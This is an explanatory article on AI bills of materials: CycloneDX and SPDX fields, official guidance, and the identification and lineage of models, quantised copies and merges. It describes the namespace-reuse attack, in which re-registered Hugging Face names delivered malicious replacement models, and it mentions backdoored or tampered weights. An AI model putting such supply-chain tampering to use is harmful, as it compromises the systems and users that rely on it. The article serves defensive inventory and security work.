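# AI bills of materials: inventories of the models, datasets and tools in deployed AI systems

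## What is an AI bill of materials?

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the parts of an AI system: its models and their datasets, its software, and the tools and outside services it calls. It also records how the parts depend on one another and, as far as its author can find out, where each one came from. Companies and governments want these lists so that when a part turns out to be faulty, they can work out which systems contain it, much as a car maker uses a parts list. Government agencies usually call the same kind of inventory an "SBOM for AI", and the term in CycloneDX, one of the two common file formats, is "ML-BOM".

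The idea of an AI bill of materials comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM). *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in 2021 by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines an SBOM as "a formal record containing the details and supply chain relationships of various components" that go into a piece of software. A component can be anything from a whole product to a single file. Components can contain other components, so an SBOM is shaped like a tree. If a program includes library X, and X includes library Z, then Z is also in the program as a transitive dependency, although nobody who worked on the program chose it.

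Serious flaws can go unnoticed in such dependencies for years. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives the usual example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that was hidden in more than 10 million software projects and came to light in December 2021. A company with a complete SBOM for each of its products could search them for the library's name, while a company without SBOMs had to check each product.

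### What a software list leaves out

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support assistant. Its engineers started from an open-weight base model, one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers learned in training. The full model needed more memory than the retailer wanted to pay for, so the engineers downloaded a quantised copy, in which a third party had stored the weights at lower numerical precision. They then used the firm's old support tickets to train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when the system loads the two together. The engineers could instead have trained the whole model further, which would have produced a fine-tune, a new model with its own full set of weights.

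The assistant has other parts besides the model. A document store holds the manuals and return policies that the assistant looks up before it answers. A model-gateway library, an ordinary code package, sends each request to one model or another. Two tool servers provide functions that the assistant can call through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The retailer wrote the server that looks up orders, and a payments firm runs the one that issues refunds. When the retailer's own machines are overloaded, the gateway sends requests to a hosted model, which an AI company runs on its own computers and sells access to. Every conversation starts with a prompt, a page of standing instructions that the customer never sees.

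The current baseline for an ordinary SBOM is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with 17 partner organisations. Under it, an SBOM "may exclude non-code files". Weights are numbers in a file, and documents and prompts are text, so an SBOM that follows the baseline can omit all of them.

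| Part of the assistant | Who supplies it | What an ordinary SBOM would typically contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model-gateway library | An open-source project | Its name, version and hash, and the libraries it needs in turn |
| Open-weight base model | An AI developer | Possibly nothing |
| Quantised copy | A third party | Possibly nothing |
| Adapter | The retailer | Possibly nothing |
| Document store | A database vendor, with the retailer's documents | The database software, without the documents |
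| Order-lookup tool server | The retailer | Its code, if the retailer counts it as part of the product |
| Refund tool server | A payments firm | The library that makes the call |
| Hosted fallback model | An AI company | The library that makes the call |
| Prompt | The retailer | Possibly nothing |

The "possibly nothing" rows include most of what determines how the assistant behaves. If the third party replaced the quantised file with a tampered one, the assistant might start giving customers bad advice, but its software list would stay the same.

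The gap also means the retailer can't use an SBOM to rule out a compromised model. According to CISA, someone who receives an SBOM should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the vulnerable component is missing from the list. That works for code libraries, which the list has to cover, but when listing weights is optional, a compromised model may be in use without appearing on the list.

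CISA counts AI systems and cloud services as possible components and accepts that its minimum elements may miss parts of AI systems, but it added no fields for those parts. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) argue that SBOM standards for traditional software "cannot meaningfully capture" datasets, trained models, fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and data pipelines. They have a stake in this conclusion because they helped write the AI extension of SPDX, the other common format, but the table suggests that they are right about the rows that matter most.

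The software list is still necessary. A flaw in the gateway library could expose every customer conversation, whichever model the system uses. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank IST, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) therefore want any AIBOM to include a full SBOM or come with one. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, likewise presents its elements for AI as additions to the general SBOM elements.

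Prompts are a less settled part of an AI bill of materials. Friedman and Leiserson propose fields for datasets and models but not for prompts, whereas AIBOM, an open-source scanner that produces these inventories, searches a company's code for prompts as well as models, agents and tools.

### Inventory, provenance and assurance

An inventory lists what is present, such as a particular quantised file, an adapter and a specific version of the gateway library. Because anyone can reuse a file's name, inventories also use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents. If a single bit of the file changes, the hash in practice changes too, so two people whose files have the same hash can be confident that the files are identical. The quantised copy and the base model have different hashes, and comparing them would not reveal that one file derives from the other.

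Provenance records where a component came from, who made it and how. Friedman and Leiserson divide a model's provenance into separate fields. The supplier is whoever the user got the model from, the origin is the organisation that first created, trained or published it, and the lineage is the model or models it derives from. For the retailer's quantised copy, the supplier might be a model-sharing website, the origin the AI developer and the lineage the base model. The third party who quantised the model could have tampered with the file, but has no clear place in this scheme, because the supplier could be either that person or the website.

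Claims about provenance need evidence, such as digital signatures and attestations. A digital signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made something or what they checked. Software engineers already use attestations for build provenance, which Zhang and colleagues describe as verifiable metadata on how an artefact was produced, who built it and from what inputs. SLSA, a framework that Google introduced in 2021, grades this evidence in four levels, from no provenance to provenance from a build system hardened against tampering.

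The information is often missing. Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, so the retailer would probably have little to enter for its hosted fallback. The two recommend keeping the field and marking the gap as a known unknown. CISA now goes further and asks SBOM authors to state whether they don't know a missing fact or are withholding it. This matters to a buyer because a supplier who is withholding a fact could still be persuaded to disclose it.

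Assurance means grounds for believing that a component is safe to use, such as test results, a security review or an outside audit. It does not follow from the other two. The retailer could know exactly which quantised file it runs and hold a valid signature from the file's maker, but the signature would prove only that the maker approved the file. The model could still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the maker planted and that appears only under conditions the maker chose.

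A signature on the inventory itself likewise shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it, but not that the list is accurate and complete. CISA places accuracy and completeness outside the scope of its minimum elements.

Model cards mix provenance with assurance. A model card describes a model's training, intended use and limits for human readers, and often includes test results. Zhang and colleagues date model cards, and a counterpart for datasets, to 2018. The base model's card would be useful to the retailer, but its test results are for the base model before anyone quantised it or added an adapter. Rajbahadur and colleagues object that such documents tend to isolate the AI parts from the software system around them.

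Even a perfect inventory would be a static description of a system. Friedman and Leiserson, who advocate AIBOMs, concede that an AIBOM cannot fully capture what a system is doing at a given moment, because modern systems retrieve outside data, call tools and respond to feedback. The retailer's staff may edit the document store every day, and the payments firm can change its refund server without telling anyone.

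The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also warns that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself, and that users have to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. The joint text calls those tools necessary for substantial protection. The French agency ANSSI, one of the joint publishers, makes the much stronger claim on its own website that the combination is enough. Its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) states that such an inventory, combined with the right tools, "effectively ensures the cybersecurity of an AI system".

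### From parts lists to AI guidance

Zhang and colleagues trace bills of materials back to the First World War, when engineering drawings listed the parts of weapons. In the 1960s IBM built a database system to track the millions of parts in NASA's Apollo spacecraft. The first version of SPDX, a format for software bills of materials, appeared in 2011, mainly to track licences. CycloneDX, designed with security in mind, followed in 2018.

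The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) began bringing companies and security researchers together to work on software bills of materials (SBOMs) in 2018. In May 2021, a US executive order on cybersecurity gave the agency 60 days to publish the minimum fields and practices for an SBOM. The list it published in July 2021 had seven data fields: supplier name, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the SBOM data, and timestamp. NTIA noted at the time that software increasingly relied on third-party services outside the build, but left how to describe them for later.

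AI entered the official discussion of SBOMs in August 2023 with a blog post by two CISA staff members, Lai and Spring. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, they argued that AI is a type of software system, so AI models "and their dependencies, including data" belong in SBOMs. They made this point in one sentence of a longer argument for ordinary security practice and did not specify any fields for recording the models or data.

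Early in 2024 the US Army asked industry how to automate the production of AIBOMs. According to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), the Army had in mind a list of the components needed to build, train, validate and configure AI models. The retailer's refund server would have no obvious place on such a list. The G7 agencies later chose to describe the whole AI system, which includes tool servers such as this one.

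*A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, set out what an SBOM for AI should be and sketched some of its elements. Detailed G7 guidance followed on 12 May 2026. The guidance is voluntary and groups the elements into seven clusters.

On 29 July 2026, CISA and its partners replaced NTIA's 2021 list of data fields for a general software bill of materials (SBOM). The new list has 17 fields, ten of them new. Eight of the 17 describe components: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependency relationship, hash value and hash algorithm. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the author's signature, the tool that generated it, and whether it was generated before, during or after the software's build.

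The update has no AI fields, but two of its changes are relevant to AI. First, "producer" replaces "supplier", which was ambiguous when distributors were involved. The retailer's quantised copy raises the same difficulty. Second, the new version covers every component, including transitive dependencies. By CISA's account, the 2021 version called only for top-level dependencies because the tools of the time could manage no more.

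### The uses that advocates claim

In June 2025, Livesay reported in *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA* that a volunteer project was working through "six primary use cases". AppSec Adventures' blog post *SBOM for AI Tiger Team Advances AI Transparency* (2025) lists the scenarios in the group's draft as compliance, vulnerability management, open-source model tracking, third-party risk, intellectual property and reproducibility. Most of the benefits that advocates promise in the wider literature fall under four uses.

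Incident response is the use closest to the original purpose of SBOMs. If news broke that someone had tampered with a popular quantised model, the retailer could search its inventories for the tampered file's hash and check within minutes whether it was running that copy. ANSSI claims that an SBOM for AI reduces response times to vulnerabilities and security breaches. Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, names incident response and risk management as the most routine uses.

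The SPDX project makes a more ambitious claim, that an inventory helps detect bad components in the first place. It describes attacks that manipulate training data or the model itself, and states that with an AI inventory such issues "would be quickly identified".

Buyers would use the inventory before they sign a contract. Friedman and Leiserson imagine a European company that wants to avoid AI systems whose training data came from outside any data-protection regime. The company could ask the vendor for an attestation or an outside assessment on that one point, without demanding the full details of the data. A vendor with good machine-readable records could meet the request with little effort.

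The last use is legal compliance. The law firm Morgan Lewis' note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the G7 guidance could help companies meet at least some of their obligations under the EU AI Act. Compliance also covers licences. If the inventory records a licence for every component, the retailer's lawyers could check whether the base model's terms allow commercial use and whether the same terms apply to the quantised copy.

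## What do the standard formats and official lists record?

An inventory can hold only what its file format allows. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common formats, have fields for models and datasets, but most of these are optional. Official guidance calls for companies to fill in some of a format's fields, but whoever writes the inventory decides which ones to fill in.

### CycloneDX

CycloneDX, a project of the software security nonprofit OWASP, has had fields for AI since version 1.5, released in June 2023. Version 1.7 followed in October 2025. In December 2025, the standards body Ecma International adopted the second edition of the formal standard, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), also called ECMA-424.

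A CycloneDX record is usually a JSON file, which is plain text made up of named fields and values. It lists each part of the system as a component with a type, and the 13 types include "machine-learning-model" and "data". The CycloneDX schema, a file of rules that programs use to check a record's structure, requires only a type and a name for each component, so a model's maker, version and hash are optional.

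OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, offers companies advice on filling in the rest. On sharing sites such as Hugging Face, a "model" is a folder of weights, configuration files and sometimes code. OWASP recommends listing the folder as one component and the files as parts of it. Many models have no version number, so the version field can hold the identifier of one saved state of the folder. If a folder holds several quantised copies, each can have its own entry. OWASP's example is a folder with four copies of one of Alibaba's Qwen models at different precisions.

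Unlike Friedman and Leiserson's scheme, CycloneDX also has a place for the third party who quantised the retailer's model. It separates a component's supplier from its manufacturer, the organisation that created it. For the quantised copy, the supplier would be the model-sharing website and the manufacturer would be the third party. If the third party was a single person, the retailer could use the "authors" field. The retailer would list the base model one level down, among the copy's ancestors in the "pedigree" field.

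A model's entry can contain a machine-readable model card. The card has fields for how developers trained the model and on which datasets, its test scores, its intended users, its limits and risks, and the kilowatt-hours used in training.

The card's design predates much of today's AI. OWASP based it largely on the TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit, since archived, because few other frameworks existed at the time. It plans significant improvements. The card currently has no dedicated fields for some basic facts about language models, such as how much text a model can process at once. Companies can add these facts as name-and-value pairs, for which OWASP has reserved standard names. The field for the learning approach allows only one of five values, which suits language models badly because developers train them in several stages. OWASP's sample card for Qwen-7B gives the approach as "supervised",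 while another sample for the same model also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A company can list a dataset by describing it inside the model card or by giving it a separate entry that the card refers to. OWASP suggests the model card for private or loosely organised data. For most security and compliance work it prefers a separate entry, because the entry can hold the dataset's own provenance and attestations.

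Dependencies go in a separate list. Each line names a component and the components it directly needs. A component that needs nothing must still have a line, with nothing after its name. If a component has no line, its dependencies may be unknown, and CycloneDX recommends that software not assume it has none. The "compositions" field lets the company state how complete a part of the inventory is, including any gaps it knows about.

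Version 1.7 added citations, which record who supplied the information in particular fields. OWASP introduced them because several tools often build one inventory in steps, which makes it hard to trace an entry to its source. In the retailer's inventory, citations could show that a scanner copied the base model's licence from the model-sharing website, while the retailer's engineers recorded the adapter's training data. If the licence turned out to be wrong, the retailer would know to recheck the other entries the scanner supplied.

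Here is a short CycloneDX 1.7 record for the quantised copy, the adapter and the support tickets:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "assistant",
      "name": "Support assistant"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "quantised-copy",
      "name": "base-model-4bit",
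      "supplier": { "name": "Model-sharing website" },
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Third party" },
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "base-model" }
        ],
        "notes": "Weights stored at 4-bit precision"
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "adapter",
      "name": "support-adapter",
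      "manufacturer": { "name": "Retailer" },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [ { "ref": "tickets" } ] }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "tickets",
      "name": "Old support tickets"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "assistant", "dependsOn": ["quantised-copy", "adapter"] },
    { "ref": "adapter", "dependsOn": ["quantised-copy"] },
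    { "ref": "quantised-copy" },
    { "ref": "tickets" }
  ]
}
```

Most of this is easy to write and read. The "bom-ref" values are labels that allow one entry to refer to another, so the adapter's model card can refer to the tickets and the dependency list can refer to every entry.

Lineage is more awkward to record. CycloneDX lists every ancestor in the same way, whether the newer model is a fine-tune, a quantised copy or an adapter, so here only the free-text note shows that the model is a quantised copy of the base model. CycloneDX also records each ancestor as a complete entry instead of a shorter reference to an existing one. OWASP wants an adapter's pedigree to include its base model, so the retailer would have to write out the base model a second time under the adapter.

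The record follows the schema's rules even though it has no hashes, licences or versions. It also lacks a model card for the quantised copy. The format recommends a model card for every model but does not require one. If someone reported a tampered copy, the retailer could not tell from this record whether it was running that file.

Checking a record against the schema doesn't show that its values are right, either. In one of OWASP's own samples, Qwen-7B scores 58.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The score is far outside the interval, but the numbers would pass because the schema only requires text in those fields. Some of the guide's other samples would fail the check. One gives the manufacturer as plain text where the schema requires a structured entry, and another misspells "compositions" as "composition". Other tools might reject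 a file that copied these samples.

### SPDX 3

SPDX belongs to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, organizes SPDX into profiles, each a set of fields for one purpose such as licensing or security. The AI profile covers a model's type, training, test results, energy use and known limits. The Dataset profile covers a dataset's size, collection and processing methods, known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

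A CycloneDX record places some entries inside others, but an SPDX record is a graph. Each model, dataset, company and licence is a separate element with its own identifier. The links between them, called relationships, are also elements, and each has a starting point, one or more end points and a type. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet, who co-chairs the project's AI and dataset work, counts 59 relationship types in the existing version.

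The excerpt below describes the retailer's adapter in SPDX 3.0. It adapts a minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "ai_AIPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:adapter",
    "creationInfo": "_:info",
    "name": "support-adapter",
    "suppliedBy": "urn:example:retailer",
    "releaseTime": "2026-09-01T00:00:00Z",
    "software_packageVersion": "3",
    "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
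    "software_downloadLocation": "urn:example:model-store:adapter"
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:adapter-data",
    "creationInfo": "_:info",
    "from": "urn:example:adapter",
    "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
    "to": ["urn:example:tickets"]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:adapter-needs",
    "creationInfo": "_:info",
    "from": "urn:example:adapter",
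    "relationshipType": "dependsOn",
    "to": ["urn:example:quantised-copy"]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:copy-lineage",
    "creationInfo": "_:info",
    "from": "urn:example:quantised-copy",
    "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "to": ["urn:example:base-model"]
  }
]
```

A complete file would open with a line that identifies the SPDX vocabulary. It would also contain elements for the tickets, the two other models and the retailer, plus a shared note (labelled "_:info" here) on who created the entries and when.

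SPDX needs only one entry for the base model, however many models derive from it, because any number of relationships can point to the same element. It also has separate relationships for training data and test data, whereas the CycloneDX model card puts both in a single list. But "descendantOf", like a CycloneDX ancestor, does not show whether the third party quantised the base model or trained it further.

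This format makes records long. Three relationships take up most of the excerpt, and the licences would add more. To conform to SPDX's *AI* profile, every model must have exactly one relationship to its declared licence and exactly one to its concluded licence. The declared licence is the one that came with the model, and the concluded licence is the one that whoever wrote the record believes applies. The base model, the quantised copy and the adapter would therefore need six more relationships. The working group's own minimal example has none, so it doesn't meet the rule. Recording both licences could still help the retailer's lawyers if the third party had published the quantised copy under terms that the base model's licence doesn't allow.

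| What the retailer wants to record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | An AI package element |
| The adapter's training data | A reference in its model card | A "trainedOn" relationship |
| The base model behind the quantised copy | A full entry in the copy's pedigree | A "descendantOf" relationship |
| The model that the adapter needs in order to run | A line in the dependency list | A "dependsOn" relationship |
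| The adapter's licence | An optional field | Two relationships, both needed for conformance |
| Who supplied the information | A citation for particular fields | A creation note for each element |
| The hosted fallback model | A service, with its provider | No service profile before version 3.1 |

CycloneDX looks easier for a small inventory that someone might read or edit by hand. SPDX is better when many models share a base model or a dataset, because a program can follow the relationships from the shared element to everything that depends on it.

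### The next versions

Neither CycloneDX 2.0 nor the final version of SPDX 3.1 appears to be out yet. OWASP has announced CycloneDX 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expects Ecma to approve it in December. The new version is due to cover, among many other things, what an AI agent may do, which tools it may call and what it has done. OWASP promises that existing inventories will keep working and that a minimal record will stay as small as it is now.

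SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January 2026 and warned that features might change or be withdrawn before the stable release. In early September, the project's download page, *Specifications*, still listed 3.0 as the current version. The candidate adds profiles for services, hardware, operations, safety and supply chains, and raises the number of relationship types to 76. Bennet describes plans for a second candidate whose scope includes AI agent security.

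The published ISO standard for SPDX, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, covers version 2.2.1, which predates the AI and Dataset profiles. The draft from ISO (2026) would update the standard to version 3.0, but it was still at the ballot stage. Until ISO adopts it, a contract that asks for an inventory "in line with the ISO standard" would not require the supplier to use any of the AI fields.

### How volunteers chose the SPDX fields

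A volunteer group that formed in 2021 developed the SPDX profiles, meeting online for an hour a week. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe the process in their experience report. By May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings and 92 people had taken part, although only 20 had attended more than six. The participants included researchers, developers, product managers and lawyers, and they made decisions by consensus.

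In early 2022 the group's members listed every field they thought might be useful. From July they compared the list with model cards and similar documents. They considered 103 candidates and accepted a field only if it was relevant, it could be represented, and the group agreed that it was necessary. The paper gives the final number as 36, but the 20 fields it reports in the AI profile and the 18 in the Dataset profile add up to 38. Five of the AI fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory. During a year-long public consultation that began in May 2023, the group received 20 proposed changes to the AI parts and accepted 16.

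The main dispute was over how much detail to ask for. Practitioners objected to early drafts that tried to capture everything about an AI system, because most organisations don't keep such detailed records. A full inventory for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes. Some of the information doesn't exist in accessible form. Even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers have used for years, don't fully disclose their sources. The group therefore put adoption ahead of completeness. For example, it gave up on listing every possible form of bias and created one field for biases already documented.

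Outsiders changed the design in other ways. After someone at a 2023 conference asked whether software could search the fields for energy use and test results, the group replaced the free text in those fields with structured values. After discussions in Japan in 2022, it merged AI lineage and data lineage into a single field on data collection, because tracking them separately would have made the format harder to adopt. Licensing specialists prompted the group to add a field for the standards that a model or dataset already meets, which auditors need.

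Rajbahadur and colleagues also report that people proposed changes for vague or narrow reasons, and that some members left important tasks unfinished when their employers' priorities shifted and they quit the group. The group responded with its acceptance criteria and a rotating core of members with the authority to decide. Rajbahadur and colleagues don't identify who wanted which field, so it's hard to tell whose interests shaped the result. They call the process action research, a method in which researchers intervene in a practical problem and study what happens, but they applied that description only afterwards.

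They then tested the format in several ways, mostly by checking whether it had a place for a given piece of information. It could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information that the EU AI Act requires for two registration duties, but not who took part in testing. It could also represent all 46 requirements that the researchers drew from eight earlier studies. Members of the project did both comparisons, and the outside reviewers of the 46 requirements said that a line-by-line check would take more time. The format also covered everything the researchers looked for in medical-device rules. Free-text fields can hold almost anything, though software can do little with the contents, and the researchers concede that the coverage was complete partly because those rules rely on free-text descriptions.

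The interviews are better evidence of what users need. Between 2022 and mid-2023, the researchers asked ten practitioners from outside the group what an AI inventory should contain, without showing them the proposed fields. SPDX 3.0 had a field for everything they mentioned except configuration and deployment, which the group put off until version 3.1 because they were hard to capture. Those are large gaps in an inventory of a running system. The retailer could describe its adapter in detail but would have no dedicated field for how the assistant uses it.

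Only one of the tests measured how much of a record a company could fill in. In 2024 a team at a large multinational software company found that the SPDX fields covered everything on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists. But for third-party models, the team could fill in only 40% of the fields automatically from online sources.

### The G7 list and the argument over a minimum

The G7 guidance of May 2026 lists information to record, which a company could put into either format. It has about 50 elements in seven clusters (Friedman and Leiserson count 48), compared with 17 fields in CISA's new list for ordinary software.

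Friedman and Leiserson object that the G7 list is not a true minimum. The word "minimum" suggests a level that every supplier should reach, and a buyer might reasonably reject an inventory that falls short of it. The list can't serve that purpose if few suppliers can meet all of it. In June 2026 they proposed a shorter list of "foundational" fields and set aside others that they consider not yet ready to standardise.

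The history of SPDX gives their objection some support, since practitioners there resisted the same kind of demand for detail. The SPDX group compromised by keeping the compulsory part small and making the other fields optional, an approach that could also work for official guidance. The G7 guidance is voluntary, so a company can already begin with the elements it knows. But a flat list of some 50 elements doesn't show the company which ones to fill in first, or show a buyer which gaps should worry it. A short core list would help with both.

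The retailer's CycloneDX record follows every rule of the schema, but its components have no version, licence or hash, all of which CISA asks for when it applies its list to a component. A buyer who asks a supplier for "a valid CycloneDX file" could receive a record with just as little information. Buyers would be safer naming the fields as well as the format, and requiring the supplier to mark any gaps as known unknowns.

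Even then, some fields would stay empty, such as the training data of a hosted model whose developer keeps it secret.

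## Can an inventory identify a model and the models it was made from?

An inventory can identify a model exactly if whoever compiles it has the model's files and can hash them. It can link the model to the models it was made from only if someone has recorded the link, because a hash doesn't show where a file came from. Customers of a hosted model can't hash its files, and they depend on the provider to tell them about the models it was made from.

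### Names, commits and hashes

The retailer's CycloneDX record identifies the quantised copy only by the name "base-model-4bit". Friedman and Leiserson advise against relying on a name alone, since names aren't always unique and organisations may shorten them in different ways. The table shows several other options for the retailer, with made-up values.

| Identifier | Example for the quantised copy | How it can fail |
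|---|---|---|
| Name | base-model-4bit | Other people can use the same name |
| Owner and name | quantiser/base-model-4bit | The name can pass to a new owner |
| Version label | "latest" | The owner can move the label to different files |
| Repository commit | 9f2c41d (shortened) | It covers a whole folder, which may hold several copies |
| Package URL | `pkg:huggingface/quantiser/base-model-4bit@9f2c41d` | Without the part after "@", it is no more exact than the owner and name |
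| File hash | A 64-character SHA-256 value | Any conversion changes it |

Developers often load a model from Hugging Face by owner and name, which fetches the newest version. A server that restarts on Friday could therefore load different weights from one that started on Monday, even though the inventory entry is the same. Developers can prevent this by requesting a particular commit, which is one saved state of the repository. A package URL gives the website, owner, name and version on one line, and for a Hugging Face model the version is the commit's identifier.

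*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a paper about network software, gives a good example of a usable record. For each model in its experiments, the paper lists the repository, numerical precision, commit and download date. The precision is worth recording because one commit can include copies of a model at several precisions.

A hash is more exact than a commit, but it covers only one file. Large models often come as several weight files, plus a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. If the retailer recorded the hash of only the first weight file, someone could change any other file without causing a mismatch. Signing tools avoid this by listing the hash of every file and signing the list, as Liu and Tsai explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

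### When a name changes owners

In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a stranger could take over a model's name on Hugging Face. A model's full name there consists of its owner's account name and the model's own name. After an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model under the old full name. Unit 42 calls this Model Namespace Reuse.

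After an owner deleted an account, downloads would fail until someone registered the name again, and the failures might alert users. Users got no such warning if the owner had first transferred the model to another account. Hugging Face redirected requests for the old name to the new one, so downloads kept working even after the owner deleted the old account. Once a stranger registered the old name, the redirect stopped and users received the stranger's model.

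Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face, still listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, researchers at Unit 42 registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a replacement model containing code that would give them access to the machine running it. Both services deployed the replacement, and the researchers then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models that have lost their owners and blocks their deployment, but Unit 42 considers anyone who fetches models by name alone still at risk.

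An inventory that listed only the owner and name would have looked the same before and after the change. If it had also listed the commit or the hashes, the retailer could have noticed that the files were different. Unit 42 recommends asking for a specific commit and, for sensitive systems, keeping a copy of the model in storage that the company controls. A private copy also helps if the owner deletes the repository, because the retailer could then no longer download the files that the commit identifies.

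### Quantised copies

The quantised copy's hash doesn't identify the base model, although the two sets of weights are nearly the same. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original, using a measure that is near 1 for closely matching weights and near 0 for unrelated ones. The copy scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

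Two people can also quantise the same model honestly and get different hashes. Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, a file format often used to run models on personal computers. To make a GGUF copy, a program such as llama.cpp usually divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, with a scale for the block. When the model runs, multiplying the number by the scale gives roughly the original weight. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.137 would be stored as 7 and read back as 0.14.

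Many types of quantisation involve searching for the scale that gives the smallest error. Different computers can round the intermediate results slightly differently, so the quantisation program sometimes chooses different scales on different computers. Liu and Tsai quantised one model on two kinds of computer with the default settings, and the files differed for three of the four types of quantisation they tried. The effect on quality was negligible. Two copies that differed in this way had perplexities (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 10.750 and 10.744. Changing one setting when building the program made the files identical for all four types.

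A security warning that gives the hash of one flawed copy could therefore miss another copy made from the same flawed weights. Even a different folder name can change the hash of the whole file when the weights are identical, because llama.cpp sometimes writes the location of a file on the publisher's computer into the finished copy.

The usual labels for quantised copies don't specify exactly how the copies were made. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the files in four popular repositories from the information on their model cards. They couldn't reproduce any of the files labelled "Q4_K_M", a common 4-bit type. In three of the repositories, the publisher had stored some parts of the model at higher precision than the standard recipe for that label specifies. When they copied the publisher's recipe and used the right build setting, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files they tried,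 bit for bit.

An inventory entry for a quantised copy should therefore include more than the name of the base model. To let someone repeat the conversion, it would need:

- the hash of the original weights
- the release of the quantisation program and the settings used to build it
- the precision of each part of the model
- the hash of any calibration file, which tells the program which weights matter most.

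Publishers rarely provide all of this. Of 198 popular GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined in August 2026, none fully recorded how the publisher had built the program, and only 19 named its release. The original weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the repositories. So the retailer could probably find the base model, but not a full account of how the third party had converted it.

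It can be hard even to tell which models are quantised copies. Hugging Face has no single marker for them, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched model names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

### What a missing link hides

The retailer's assistant has three sets of weights on its own machines or in their ancestry. Here they are with made-up, shortened hashes:

| Component | Who made it | Hash | Declared link |
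|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | AI developer | 4be1… | None |
| Quantised copy | Third party | c07a… | Derives from the base model |
| Adapter | Retailer | 92df… | Needs the quantised copy |

Suppose the AI developer announces that an intruder tampered with the base model during training, and gives the model's name and hash, 4be1. The retailer searches its inventory for the hash and finds no match among the files it runs, because it never downloaded the original. A search for the name might find "base-model-4bit", but only because the third party kept the old name when it named its copy. If the third party had called its copy "helpdesk-mini", the name search would fail too.

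Declared links solve this problem by letting the retailer trace the base model to its quantised copy, and then to the adapter that needs that copy. If the inventory didn't link the copy to the base model, the search would miss both the copy and the adapter, even with a correct hash for every file. If only the link between the adapter and the copy were missing, the retailer would find the copy but might not realise that it also had to retest the adapter, or train a new one for the copy's replacement.

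The longer a chain of models is, the less likely it is to be fully recorded. Suppose a model has five links between it and its earliest ancestor, and each publisher has a 90% chance of naming the parent. If the publishers act independently, the chance that the whole chain is recorded is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. A gap near the model does the most damage because it cuts the model off from more of its ancestors.

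### Merged models

A developer can merge two models by combining their weights. If the merge is a weighted average, with 70% from the first model and 30% from the second, a weight that is 0.20 in the first and 0.10 in the second becomes 0.17. The merged model has two parents, and each may have a long ancestry, so the merged model's ancestry is a network rather than a single chain.

CycloneDX and SPDX can both record more than one parent model, but a list of parents doesn't show the proportions in which they were merged. The retailer would need to put those in a note. Researchers can sometimes recover the proportions from the merged model's weights, as Bin Adil and Aamir did for a merge whose maker had published the recipe, but they need the likely parents for comparison.

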